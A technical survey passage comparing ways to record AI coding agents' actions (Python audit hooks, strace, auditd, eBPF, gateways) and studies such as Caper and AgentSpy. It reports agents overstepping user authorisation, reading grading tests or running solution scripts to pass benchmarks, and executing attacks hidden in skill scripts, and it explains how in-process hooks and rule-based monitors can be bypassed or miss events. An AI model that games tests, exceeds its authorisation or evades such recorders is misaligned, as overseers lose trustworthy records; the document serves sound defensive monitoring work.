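The definition of an overeager action treats changes and reads differently. An action is overeager if the request didn't authorise it and it either changes something or reads something in a listed sensitive place, such as the folder with SSH keys. An unauthorised read of any other file doesn't count. This keeps the number of alarms down, but whoever writes the list has to know in advance which files matter, and could easily forget `orders.csv`. The definition also depends on what the request authorises, so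 an effect record alone isn't enough to establish that an action was unauthorised.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, across four agent products and six models. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, agents overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. In a separate set of 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user allowed. When Qu and colleagues removed that passage, it overstepped in 13.

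Two people then labelled 50 of the runs by hand. The rules had flagged 25 of these, including all 19 that the people labelled overeager. Qu and colleagues attribute the six false alarms mainly to one type of scenario, in which the copy of the final folder was empty and a rule was therefore trivially true. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people saw the start of the prompt, the verdict and the names of the rules that had fired, but not everything the agent had done. They could hardly have found an action that the record had missed.

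This design has a large gap for ephemeral programs. A Python program that deletes a file with `os.remove` never calls `rm`, so the shell log doesn't record the deletion, although the snapshots will show that the file is missing. If the program only reads a file, neither source records the read. For the order summary, the event stream would contain the command's text, and the snapshots of the project folder would be identical. Qu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for changes made through remote services.

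### Running the command first

Caper, by Wu and colleagues, relies on system calls instead, so it also covers what happens inside a Python program. It keeps the agent in a container without network access. When the agent proposes a shell command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command while logging its system calls, and holds back the output. The approver then reads a report of the effects. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

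The full log is too long and repetitive for the approver, so Caper shortens it. It removes the file accesses that the shell and the logging tool make every time. It keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of protected files, such as those with passwords. It then groups repeated events. The report has a target size of 4 KB and a limit of 8 KB, and it includes counts of the omitted events.

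In one example, the agent runs a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests that it checks the project's dependencies. The 165 KB log contains 353 facts about files and three processes. The 3.4 KB report shows that the script read `.env`, a file with credentials, then printed something and tried to connect to three addresses. No file changed. The approver blocked the command.

All the connection attempts in the report went to port 53, which computers use to look up the addresses of websites. With the network off, the script probably never contacted its real destination. The report is good evidence that the script read the credentials and tried to reach the network, but weaker evidence of where it would have sent the credentials.

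Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of normal development requests that cause harm if carried out carelessly. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The rate was between 14.8% and 21.2% with six existing systems, and 6.7% with Caper. These figures use Wu and colleagues' own corrections to the benchmark's scoring. Under the original scoring, Caper still had the lowest rate, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% for the best existing system. However, agents completed fewer tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%).

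The contribution of the effects is clearer in the 102 tasks with hidden damage. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that blocks the safe version has made a mistake.

| What the approver saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
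| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without differences in file contents | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than showing it observed ones, but it still blocked most of the harmless commands. With observed effects, it could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. Wu and colleagues ran each task once, so differences of a few tasks may be due to chance, but the gap between 61.8% and 1.0% is far too large to be.

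Caper's report omits temporary files, so it suits a quick decision better than an audit. On SABER, the median report was 0.9 KB and the median log was 62.5 KB. The full logs of a thousand typical commands would take up roughly 60 MB, so an organisation could easily keep the logs as well as the reports.

A trial run can also differ from a real one. In Caper's container, the order summary would fail at the upload and leave `/tmp/s.json.gz` behind. For real deployments, Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording proxy, which stands in for the remote servers and returns placeholder responses. With the proxy, the program would delete the compressed file and print "done", although the reporting site had received nothing. Caper runs an allowed command only once and returns that output, so the agent would probably tell the user that the totals had been sent, which would be false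 unless the proxy later forwarded the request.

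## Recording from inside the interpreter

When the order summary runs, Python opens `orders.csv`, starts gzip and builds the web request. A recorder inside the Python process can log each of these steps, including details that are hard to get from outside, such as the request before encryption. The harness can replace the functions that perform these steps with versions that also log them, or it can register an audit hook, a function that Python calls just before certain operations.

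The recorder has to be in place before the program starts. Each time Python starts, it looks for a module called `sitecustomize` and normally runs it before the program, whether the program comes from a file, from `-c` or from a heredoc. A harness can put its recorder in a file called `sitecustomize.py` and add that file's folder to `PYTHONPATH`, an environment variable that lists extra folders where Python looks for modules. Any other Python process the program starts normally inherits the variable and loads the recorder too.

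### Replacing functions

Programmers call this technique monkey patching. Here is a version for `open`, where `record` stands for any function that writes a line to a log:

```
import builtins
original_open = builtins.open

def logged_open(path, *args, **kwargs):
    try:
        f = original_open(path, *args, **kwargs)
    except OSError as error:
        record("open", path, repr(error))
        raise
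    record("open", path, "opened")
    return f

builtins.open = logged_open
```

The code keeps a reference to the original function, then replaces the function with a wrapper. When the order summary calls `open("orders.csv")`, the wrapper calls the original, logs the result and returns the open file. The harness would wrap the functions that start processes and open connections in the same way.

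Because the wrapper gets control back after the call, it can log whether the call succeeded. *PyTracer* (2021), a tool for finding numerical errors in Python programs, uses wrappers to save each function's arguments and return values. When Python doesn't allow part of a module to be overwritten, PyTracer keeps the original and warns the user. An audit recorder should likewise record these cases, so that the log shows where it has gaps.

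The main weakness is that each wrapper records calls to only one function. A program that reads the orders with `pathlib.Path("orders.csv").read_text()`, which is ordinary Python, opens the file through a different function, so the wrapper above records nothing.

yProv4DV, a library that Padovani and Fiore (2026), in *yProv4DV*, built to make scientific plots reproducible, shows how much work it takes to cover the other routes. It intercepts `open` and supports a list of popular data libraries, including pandas and NumPy. If a script reads a file through some other library, yProv4DV may miss it, and the user has to name the file by hand. For outputs, it compares snapshots of the working directory from before and after the run, so it would find none for the order summary.

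By default, yProv4DV also copies input files of up to 50 MB. An auditor could use the copy of `orders.csv` to work out what the total should have been. In a benchmark of 30 runs, starting and closing the library took about 1.9 seconds regardless of data size, and a plot from an 8 KB file took 2.6 seconds instead of 1.2. That delay hardly matters for a figure in a paper, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that runs dozens of short probes in a session.

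Network libraries have the same problem. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder of the same name for AI agents. The recorder has hooks for four popular packages that send web requests: httpx, requests, aiohttp and urllib3. The order summary instead uses `urllib.request`, from Python's standard library, so these hooks would not record its upload.

### Python's audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python has had a more systematic mechanism. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, the design document for it, gives two reasons why monitoring from the operating system wasn't enough. The first is missing context. A system monitor may report that something started listening on port 5678, but not what the program was doing at the time. The second is that a company may watch for the command `curl` while Python downloads the same file with a function of its own. (The stand-ins for `rm` and `curl`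 in Qu and colleagues' shell log have exactly this gap.)

Python's developers therefore placed calls to `sys.audit` inside the operations themselves, many of them deep in the interpreter. Each call passes the name of an event and its arguments to every registered hook. Whichever route a program takes to Python's own file-opening code, the same event fires, so the `pathlib` example would appear in the log. The Python documentation's *Audit events table* lists these events, among many others:

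| Event | Arguments |
|---|---|
| `compile` | source, filename |
| `open` | path, mode, flags |
| `subprocess.Popen` | executable, args, cwd, env |
| `urllib.Request` | fullurl, data, headers, method |
| `socket.connect` | self, address |
| `os.remove` | path, dir_fd |

To register a hook, a program passes a function to `sys.addaudithook`. This one writes a line of JSON, a common text format for data, for each of the six events:

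```
import json, sys
WATCH = {"compile", "open", "subprocess.Popen",
         "urllib.Request", "socket.connect", "os.remove"}
log = open("/var/log/agent/effects.jsonl", "a", buffering=1)

def hook(event, args):
    if event not in WATCH:
        return
    frame = sys._getframe()
    while frame and frame.f_code.co_filename != "<stdin>":
        frame = frame.f_back
    line = frame.f_lineno if frame else None
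    entry = {"event": event, "line": line, "args": args}
    log.write(json.dumps(entry, default=repr) + "\n")

sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

The middle part finds the line of code responsible. Python keeps a stack of the functions currently running, and the loop goes back through it until it reaches the program itself, which Python labels `<stdin>` when the program is passed in through a heredoc. A real recorder would also write the time and the process ID.

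Python also raises events for the library files it loads and for small pieces of code inside those libraries. Without these, and with two long values shortened, the order summary would produce roughly this log on Linux:

```
{"event": "compile", "line": null, "args": [null, "<stdin>"]}
{"event": "open", "line": 2, "args": ["orders.csv", "r", 524288]}
{"event": "open", "line": 3, "args": ["/tmp/s.json", "w", 524865]}
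{"event": "subprocess.Popen", "line": 5, "args": ["gzip", ["gzip", "/tmp/s.json"], null, null]}
{"event": "open", "line": 6, "args": ["/tmp/s.json.gz", "r", 524288]}
{"event": "urllib.Request", "line": 7, "args": ["https://reports.example.com/upload", "b'\\x1f\\x8b...'", {}, "POST"]}
{"event": "socket.connect", "line": 7, "args": ["<socket.socket ...>", ["203.0.113.10", 443]]}
{"event": "os.remove", "line": 8, "args": ["/tmp/s.json.gz", -1]}
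```

The most valuable entry is `urllib.Request`. Once the request is encrypted, an observer on the network can see which server the program contacted and roughly how much it sent, but can't see the `/upload` path or the data. The hook receives both before encryption. The data begins with `\x1f\x8b`, which marks a gzip file, and anyone can decompress the full value to get the count and total. The auditor can then answer the first question, whether the program sent a summary or the full list of customers.

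The log would also show if the reporting site redirected Python to a second host, because Python would raise another `urllib.Request` event with the new address. For the common types of redirect, the new request carries no data, so the auditor could conclude that the second host did not receive the totals.

The line numbers are useful when a program does the same thing in several places. If a longer script opened forty files and one was a private key, the entry for the key would show which statement opened it.

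### Attempts and failures

Python raises audit events before it performs an operation, so they record only attempts. An `open` entry looks the same whether or not the file exists. Function wrappers are better here because they can log the result.

A reader can often infer the result from later entries anyway. If a leftover `/tmp/s.json.gz` had stopped gzip, the log would end with the entry for line 5. If the site had answered the upload with an error, the log would have no `os.remove` entry. But a program that catches its own errors and carries on would leave no such clue.

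The recorder can fail too. In Python, an error inside a hook stops the operation that triggered it. If the disk with the log were full, the hook above could not write its line, and the program could not open `orders.csv`. That suits a company that would rather stop work than lose part of the record. By default, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric instead logs its own errors and lets the agent continue. This is friendlier to users, but an auditor must check the recorder's error log before treating a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

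Hooks can also slow a program down. Dower reports that without any hook attached, the audit calls made no significant difference to Python's standard benchmarks, and most results were between 5% faster and 5% slower. How much a hook slows the program depends on what the hook does, and one that writes every library file to disk will be slower than the one above.

### Capturing the source text

When a program is passed to Python as a heredoc, the hook doesn't capture its text, and neither does the kernel's record of program starts. Python has to compile a program before running it, so the `compile` event is the natural place to capture source code. But the source is `null` in the log above because Python compiles a heredoc directly from the input stream and doesn't pass the text to the hook. With `python3 -c`, a separate event, `cpython.run_command`, contains the code, but the matching event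 for standard input, `cpython.run_stdin`, has no arguments.

The harness can fix this by reading the heredoc into a string and then compiling that string. The `compile` event then contains the exact text Python received, including any values the shell filled in, which the trajectory lacks.

Even without this fix, the event can record code that nobody thought to save. If Python loads a stray `csv.py` in place of its own module, the hook receives the file's complete text. Dower mentions that developers often run into this mix-up by accident. If Python keeps a compiled copy of the stray file and uses it in later runs, those runs produce no `compile` event for the file, but an `open` event still contains the copy's path.

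The event also covers code that a program generates while it runs. If a script decodes a scrambled string and executes the result, the log contains both the decoder and the decoded text. The decoded text can matter more than the original source, because a reader may be unable to tell from the source what the string contains.

### PowerShell script block logging

Microsoft built a log of this kind into PowerShell, its scripting language and command shell, several years before Python had audit hooks. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) explains that attackers had adopted PowerShell because it is easier to write than C++ and powerful enough for their purposes. The company's security staff assumed that an attacker was already on the machine, and they wanted to answer questions afterwards such as "Was any dynamic code invoked, and what was it?" They couldn't answer that by searching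 the disk if the attacker had typed the code, passed it on the command line or generated it with another script.

When script block logging is on, PowerShell writes the text of each block of code to the Windows event log as event 4104. A block can be a typed command, a function or a whole script. Each block has an ID, and PowerShell splits the text across several events if it is too long for one. PowerShell logs each block when it compiles it, so generated code appears in the form that runs.

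Microsoft's example is a script that decrypts an encrypted string and runs the result. The log has four entries: the decryption function, the line with the unreadable string, the instruction to run the decrypted result, and `Write-Host 'Pwnd'`, the command that was hidden in the string. If somebody has replaced a familiar command with a malicious function of the same name, an entry that uses the command will look harmless, but the log also contains the replacement's definition.

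By default, PowerShell logs a block only the first time it is used, so the log doesn't show how often the code ran. A second setting adds events 4105 and 4106 whenever a block starts and finishes, but makes the log very large. Most companies only think of script block logging after an incident, so PowerShell also records blocks that contain text typical of malicious scripts, unless an administrator has turned logging off altogether.

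Current versions still include the feature, but Microsoft warns in *about_Logging_Windows* that passwords used by a script can end up in the log, where an attacker who takes over the machine may find them. Microsoft recommends encrypting the entries with a public key and keeping the private key on another machine. A Python recorder needs a similar precaution, since `urllib.Request` passes the hook the whole request, including headers that may contain a login token.

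Like any record of source code, script block logging doesn't list the files that a script opened or the data that it sent.

### Gaps in coverage

The Python hook records six of the order summary's ten effects. It misses the final `print` because Python raises no event for writing to standard output. It also misses three effects of gzip, which reads `/tmp/s.json`, creates `/tmp/s.json.gz` and removes the original. gzip is a separate program written in C, so the hook can record that Python started gzip but not what gzip did.

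Native code, which is compiled code that Python loads into its own process, causes a similar gap. Many Python libraries do their most intensive computation in C or Rust, and this code can call the operating system directly. In the order summary, for example, the encryption library OpenSSL reads a list of trusted certificates from the disk to check the reporting site's identity, and no `open` event records the read.

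Python's audit events may miss harmful actions. Some database drivers open their network connections from C, so a program could change a customer's record on a company server without raising a `socket.connect` event. SQLite keeps a database in an ordinary file. When a program opens one, Python raises `sqlite3.connect` with the database's name, but it lists no event for changing or deleting rows.

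The amount of detail also depends on the HTTP library. The `urllib.Request` event covers only Python's own `urllib`. Programs that use the requests package still trigger the `http.client.send` event, which includes the data sent. httpx implements HTTP itself, so the log would contain little more than the server's address.

A Python hook records only Python code, and an agent can switch to JavaScript or a shell script in its next tool call. The malicious script in Bühler and colleagues' example is a shell script that runs curl, so a Python hook would have missed the theft of the SSH keys. Building a recorder for every language an agent might use is a lot of work, and a new tool can add a language that has no recorder. A recorder at the kernel avoids this problem because programs in all languages open files through the same system calls.

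Heimes (2021), who approved the hooks for inclusion in Python, pointed out that they may not fire very late in Python's shutdown, so the audit trail may also have a small gap at the end of a run.

### Careless and hostile programs

The hooks leave Python's functions available and report when a program uses them. "This is not sandboxing", Dower writes in the proposal. Earlier attempts to build a sandbox into Python all failed because Python itself needs the functions that a sandbox would have to remove. For example, blocking all compilation of text would also stop Python from importing modules.

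Python has no function for removing a hook, but the *sys* page of its documentation warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass one added from Python. For security purposes, the page advises adding hooks from C before the interpreter starts, and removing or closely watching modules that can change arbitrary memory. Following this advice makes the recorder harder to disable or bypass than the `sitecustomize` version above, although the hook still runs inside the process it is recording.

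The hook and the program share the same memory and permissions, so if the hook can write to the log file, the program can too. A hostile program could in principle change the record as well as avoid it. So Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric treats its own record as untrusted input once the agent's program has run. Before using the folder that contains the record, it removes and notes any links or special files that the program has planted there.

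Most of the damage described so far involved no attempt to hide it. If the agent in Qu and colleagues' tidying scenario deleted `.env.old` with `os.remove`, the audit hook would log the path and the line number. Code that is merely careless isn't written to interfere with the recorder, so its log mainly lacks the operations that the recorder doesn't cover.

An auditor can't always tell beforehand whether a program was hostile. An ordinary agent can produce hostile code after reading a web page with hidden instructions, like the one in Zheng and colleagues' test. The log entries from such code are still useful leads. An entry showing an upload to an unknown server is worth investigating, since code designed to hide its activity is unlikely to have faked it. The absence of such an entry is much weaker evidence, and the auditor would need a record from outside the process to rule out an upload.

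## Recording at the operating system boundary

The kernel can keep a record from outside the process. Ordinary programs run in a restricted processor mode and can't operate the disk or the network card themselves, so they have to make system calls. The kernel can log each call, the process that made it and the result.

Programs in every language use the same system calls, so one recorder covers both Python and gzip. Starting a child process also takes a system call, which lets the recorder follow each new process. A kernel log of the order summary therefore includes gzip's three effects and OpenSSL's reading of the certificate list, all of which a Python audit hook misses.

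A program can map a file into its memory and then change the file by writing to that memory, without a system call for each change, so a log of system calls won't show each one. Linux also has interfaces for submitting many operations together, which a recorder has to cover separately. The kernel doesn't have Python's line numbers, so its log can't show which statement opened a file.

### ptrace and strace

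ptrace is a system call that lets one process control another. Debuggers depend on it, and so does strace, a diagnostic tool that prints the system calls a program makes. The kernel stops the program as it enters each call, and strace reads the arguments from the program's memory. The kernel then carries out the call and stops the program again so that strace can read the result. With the option `-f`, strace also follows child processes.

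If the harness ran the order summary under `strace -f`, the output would include lines like these (the order figures are made up):

```
read(0, "import csv, json, os, subprocess"..., 4096) = 435
write(3, "{\"orders\": 12, \"total\": 840.5}", 30) = 30
write(1, "done\n", 5) = 5
```

In the first line, Python reads its own source from standard input. strace prints only 32 characters of each string by default, but with a higher limit the log would contain all 435 characters of the program as Python received them. In the second line, Python writes the count and the total to `/tmp/s.json`. A recorder at the kernel can therefore preserve both the source and the figures if it copies the data passed in each call. Recorders meant for continuous use normally omit this data because it takes up a lot of space and may include passwords.

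strace is slow, since every call means two stops and several switches between the program and strace. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, rate ptrace "poor" for efficiency. On the other hand, the program can't run ahead of strace, so a heavy load slows the program down and doesn't cause lost events. ptrace also works in places such as serverless containers, where the user has no access to the underlying machine and the other kernel mechanisms are out of reach. A process can have only one tracer at a time, so strace can't follow a program that a debugger already controls.

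These properties suit a harness that must record a few short programs in detail. The delay would be hard to accept on a machine where agents compile software all day.

### The Linux audit subsystem

Administrators usually call Linux's own logging system auditd, after its background program. They load rules that specify which system calls to record, for example every attempt by a certain user to open a file. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing real-time systems, describes how the kernel applies these rules. The kernel compares each system call with the rules. If one matches, the kernel puts a record in a memory buffer and lets the program continue. auditd collects the records from the buffer and stores them.

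The program doesn't have to wait for the disk, so it can produce records faster than auditd stores them. According to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, the buffer holds 64 outstanding records by default. When the buffer is full, the kernel waits for space, by default for up to a minute, and then ignores the loss, logs a warning or halts the machine, depending on the administrator's settings.

One system call often produces several records. In an example from Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files*, a user runs `cat /etc/ssh/sshd_config` without permission to read the file. The first record contains the process, the user and the result, `success=no exit=-13`, meaning the kernel denied permission. Three others contain the working directory, the file's path and the command line. All four share a time stamp and serial number, so a reader can match them. The first record can't hold the path because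 it stores only the system call's first four arguments, as hexadecimal numbers, and for a file name that number is a memory address.

With rules for program starts, file opens, connections and deletions, the order summary would leave roughly the log below. This simplified version shows system calls by name instead of number, puts the network address in readable form, and omits the housekeeping and many fields.

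```
0.012:501 SYSCALL  execve  success=yes ppid=4100 pid=4101 comm="python3"
0.012:501 EXECVE   argc=1 a0="python3"
0.050:733 SYSCALL  openat  success=yes pid=4101 comm="python3"
0.050:733 CWD      cwd="/home/ana/shop"
0.050:733 PATH     name="orders.csv" nametype=NORMAL
0.052:735 SYSCALL  openat  success=yes pid=4101 comm="python3"
0.052:735 PATH     name="/tmp/s.json" nametype=CREATE
0.054:741 SYSCALL  execve  success=yes ppid=4101 pid=4102 comm="gzip"
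0.054:741 EXECVE   argc=2 a0="gzip" a1="/tmp/s.json"
0.056:752 SYSCALL  openat  success=yes pid=4102 comm="gzip"
0.056:752 PATH     name="/tmp/s.json" nametype=NORMAL
0.057:753 SYSCALL  openat  success=yes pid=4102 comm="gzip"
0.057:753 PATH     name="/tmp/s.json.gz" nametype=CREATE
0.058:754 SYSCALL  unlink  success=yes pid=4102 comm="gzip"
0.058:754 PATH     name="/tmp/s.json" nametype=DELETE
0.061:756 SYSCALL  openat  success=yes pid=4101 comm="python3"
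0.061:756 PATH     name="/tmp/s.json.gz" nametype=NORMAL
0.140:902 SYSCALL  connect success=yes pid=4101 comm="python3"
0.140:902 SOCKADDR addr=203.0.113.10 port=443
0.310:911 SYSCALL  unlink  success=yes pid=4101 comm="python3"
0.310:911 PATH     name="/tmp/s.json.gz" nametype=DELETE
```

Nine of the program's ten effects have an entry in the log. The final `print` is missing because the rules don't cover writing to a file or stream that is already open. For the same reason, the log shows that Python connected to the server but not whether it sent anything.

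The log also lacks the program's source, because the audit subsystem doesn't copy what Python reads from standard input. The URL is missing too, because Python looks up `reports.example.com` before it connects and gives the kernel only a numerical address. The `/upload` path and the summary travel inside the encrypted connection.

Failed calls in the log can be part of operations that succeeded. Python looks for gzip in one folder after another, so a real log would probably contain a few failed program starts before the successful one. If the program had set a time limit for the upload, the connection would typically appear with `success=no`, because the kernel returns "in progress" at once and finishes connecting in the background. An auditor who filtered out failures would then miss the upload.

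### Programs attached to kernel events

eBPF is a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches a program to an event, such as the start of a system call, and the kernel runs it whenever the event occurs. Before loading the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), a program attached to a kernel function has access to all of that function's arguments. It passes what it records through a shared buffer to a collector outside the kernel.

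An eBPF program that runs at the start of a system call records attempts, including those the kernel then refuses. Recording the result requires a second program at the end of the call, and Houssel and colleagues found that this roughly doubles the work per event. They prefer security hooks, the points where the kernel checks whether its security rules allow an operation. A single program placed there, after all the other checks, records only operations that passed. By then the kernel has also made its own copy of the call's arguments. At the start of the call, the arguments may still be in the monitored program's memory, where they can change. Security hooks cover fewer kinds of activity than system calls do, and an auditor who wants to see failed attempts still needs to record the system calls.

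In tests by Houssel and colleagues, recording one kind of event at the start of the system call added about 1% to 2% to processor time for network connections and program starts, and 8% to 9% for creating files. They also compared ways of limiting the record to one container. In the program-start test, attaching the recorder to the container added 0.45%. Running it for every process and discarding irrelevant events inside the kernel added 0.85%, and discarding them afterwards added 1.66%. A harness that gives each agent its own container can attach the recorder to that container, but it would then miss the work of services outside it.

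### Overhead and lost events

Overhead is much larger when a recorder covers many kinds of calls on a busy machine. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) configured several recorders to log about 80 system calls, including reads and writes, and tuned each for its best performance. They tested the recorders on a benchmark that imitates a mail server's file activity and on a script that repeatedly starts a small program.

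auditd lost nothing, but the script took about five times as long and the file benchmark about eight times. sysdig, a popular monitoring tool, captured everything only after the researchers slowed the benchmarks down about threefold. On a newer machine with 12 processor cores, it lost over 95% of events in the worst case. Tracee and Tetragon, two eBPF-based security tools, lost about 90% of the file benchmark's events, although Tetragon's developers may never have meant it for this kind of logging.

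A recorder based on eBPF can still lose most of its data. Sekar and colleagues traced the problem largely to how records leave the kernel. On a 12-core machine, putting a record in the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the collector took about 2.9. At 3.7 microseconds per system call, a recorder can handle a few hundred thousand calls a second, but a busy machine may make millions. Their recorder, eAudit, gathers 100 records before using the shared buffer and wakes the collector once every eight batches, which cuts the time per call to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds.

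eAudit lost no events in any test, even at 17 million calls a second. Its collector used 4% to 5% as much processor time as the two original benchmarks. The effect on running time was larger, with an average increase of 18% across all seven benchmarks, or 5.8% without the three designed to make as many system calls as possible. The records were also small, at 17 bytes on average compared with 850 for auditd, which produced 26 GB in three minutes of the file benchmark.

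Houssel and colleagues later tested eAudit independently and also found no lost events. In the same study, SPADE, a research system that builds a graph of system activity from auditd's records, lost between 91% and 99% of events. Sekar and colleagues had earlier found that auditd lost nothing, but they had tuned it and let it slow the benchmarks down. Houssel and colleagues kept SPADE's default settings and counted the events in its final output, so the missing records may have disappeared in auditd's buffer or later, inside SPADE.

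*APTSHIELD* (2021) reports much lower overhead for auditd, a drop of about 0.3% in the score on UnixBench, which mixes calculations with file and process tests. The overhead depends on how often the workload makes system calls that match the audit rules, so none of these figures applies to auditd in general.

Recording probably slows agents less than the file benchmark, since agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. AgentSight, the eBPF recorder by Zheng and colleagues, slowed agent tasks by 2.9% on average, and a similar tool by Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), described in *AgentLoupe*, slowed them by at most 8%. But a single command that searches a whole disk or installs hundreds of packages can produce a burst of events. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, found that slow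 logging left most attack events without an entry in the systems they studied. auditd's status report includes the number of records lost, which a harness should save with each log. Without that number, an auditor can't tell whether a missing entry means that nothing happened.

### The network gateway

A gateway is a machine or program that all traffic from the agent's environment has to pass through. Some gateways also block connections to hosts that aren't on an approved list. For the order summary, a gateway log might contain this entry:

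```
0.140 10.0.0.5:51514 -> 203.0.113.10:443 host=reports.example.com sent=1020 received=4870
```

The gateway can log the host name because Python normally sends it in readable form when setting up an encrypted connection, so that a server hosting several sites can choose the right certificate. The gateway can also log the earlier lookup of the site's address.

The auditor can use the byte counts to answer part of the first question. If `orders.csv` is 40 MB, the program can't have sent the whole list in a connection that carried about a kilobyte, though it could still have sent one customer's details.

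The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to log the URL and the data. It does this by posing as the reporting site, reading the request and then opening a second encrypted connection to the real site. Programs in the agent's environment have to trust the gateway's certificate. Python's `urllib` normally uses the operating system's list of trusted certificates, but the popular `requests` package uses its own, so an administrator may need to configure it separately. Otherwise the gateway causes the upload to fail, which changes the run it was meant to record. The gateway can also read every password and login token that passes through it.

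Zheng and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both attach eBPF programs to the encryption library's functions, where the text is still readable. This works only for libraries that the tool supports.

A gateway doesn't record files, and it can't identify which process opened a connection. It also misses connections that stay on the machine, such as one to a local database.

For the order summary, the recorders would hold the following:

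| | Python recorder | Kernel recorder | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program text | Yes, if the harness compiles it from a string | Only if it copies the data Python reads | No |
| Line responsible | Yes | No | No |
| Opening of `orders.csv` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Files gzip opened or deleted | No | Yes | No |
| Server | Host name and address | Address and port | Address and usually host name |
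| URL | Yes | No | Only with decryption |
| Uploaded data | Yes, before encryption | In encrypted form at most | Size, and contents only with decryption |
| Programs in other languages | Each needs its own recorder | Covered | Covered |

### AgentSpy

AgentSpy, by Bühler and colleagues, combines kernel and network records of an agent's whole run. Each run starts from the same disk image in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Inside the microVM, auditd logs the system calls of the agent and its child processes, and a plugin called laurel converts the records to JSON. Zeek, a network monitor, logs the traffic, and AgentSpy uses that log to match IP addresses in the audit records to host names.

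The researchers ran 77 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark using OpenAI's Codex harness, three times with each of three models. Each task comes with tests that check the result and a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for that kind of work.

For each run, AgentSpy counts how often the agent started each program, opened each file and contacted each host. To compare two runs, it converts the counts to shares, so that *p_a*(*r*) is the share of run *a*'s connections that went to host *r*. The host similarity of runs *a* and *b* is the sum over all hosts of the smaller of *p_a*(*r*) and *p_b*(*r*), divided by the sum of the larger. AgentSpy does the same for programs and files and averages the three results. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the runs had no programs, files or hosts in common.

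In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar than a set that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the one with the most different skill instructions. The score also ignores quantity, so doubling a run's connections to every host doesn't change its score for hosts. That is sensible for judging consistency, but not for noticing that an agent sent a report twice. The counts also omit the order of events and the process responsible, so an auditor would need the underlying log to find that the same program read a private key and made a connection.

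Connection counts can also overstate the number of requests. The log shows that the code contacted Crossref, but the 35 connections for seven titles, mentioned earlier, were probably not 35 requests. That is exactly five per title, and in three runs of that task, every count for Crossref and two other scholarly databases is a multiple of five. When a site has several addresses, Linux may call `connect` on each of them to choose the best one, without sending anything. Each lookup may therefore have involved one request and four such calls.

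### When the tests pass

Bühler and colleagues then looked at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. Two of the researchers independently checked AgentSpy's reports for activity unrelated to the task and for results reached without the skill's guidance. They flagged a combination if either appeared in any of the three runs.

| | glm-5.3-flash | deepseek-v4-flash | gpt-5.6-terra | Total |
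|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations examined | 21 | 27 | 40 | 88 |
| Unrelated activity | 3 | 11 | 2 | 16 |
| – exploring the environment | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| – unrequested network access | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| – reading the grading tests | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Result without the skill's guidance | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

Some combinations fall into more than one of the three subgroups. Overall, 18% showed unrelated activity, and 7% involved reading the test files that grade the agent's work. All six of these test-reading cases came from one model. In two other cases, counted under missing guidance, the same model ran the benchmark's solution script, so passing the test did not show that it could do the task.

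The 18% figure depends on a broad definition of "unrelated". In one flagged run, an agent asked to find fabricated citations searched the web through DuckDuckGo after a database returned only approximate matches. The task didn't specify a web search, but many users would consider it a reasonable next step, and it is much easier to defend than reading the grading tests.

The study compared AgentSpy with tests of the final result, not with trajectories. If an agent opens a test file with the command `cat`, the trajectory contains that command too. The figures are good evidence that unwanted activity can go unnoticed when tests pass, but they don't measure how much of that activity would appear only in a kernel record.

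### The attack that AgentSpy missed

For its security tests, AgentSpy uses Falco, a monitoring tool that applies rules to system calls through eBPF. The rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's working folder, running programs from untrusted places, gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts not on an approved list.

Bühler and colleagues chose five attacks, each hidden in a script that came with a skill. They ran every task five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction and in none of the 25 without it. Falco detected 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no alarm in the 32 runs where no attack took place. Those 32 runs covered only five tasks, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use could still be several per cent.

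All four misses involved the same backdoor attack, in which the script added an attacker's server to the project's Git settings as a place to send code. The agent never sent any code there, and the settings file was inside its working folder, where the rules allow changes. The harm would come later, when somebody pushed code to that server.

The first step of the attack changed the settings file, and a kernel recorder logging all file activity would have recorded it. But these tests used only Falco, which reports only the calls that match a rule. When Falco misses a step like this, an investigator has no general log to search with a better rule. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by saving the material first and applying rules afterwards, which takes more storage.

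### Run time

To measure the slowdown, Bühler and colleagues ran twelve combinations of task and model, each ten times with monitoring and ten times without. None of the twelve differences was statistically significant. In eight, the median run was faster with monitoring, which must be chance, because recording takes extra work.

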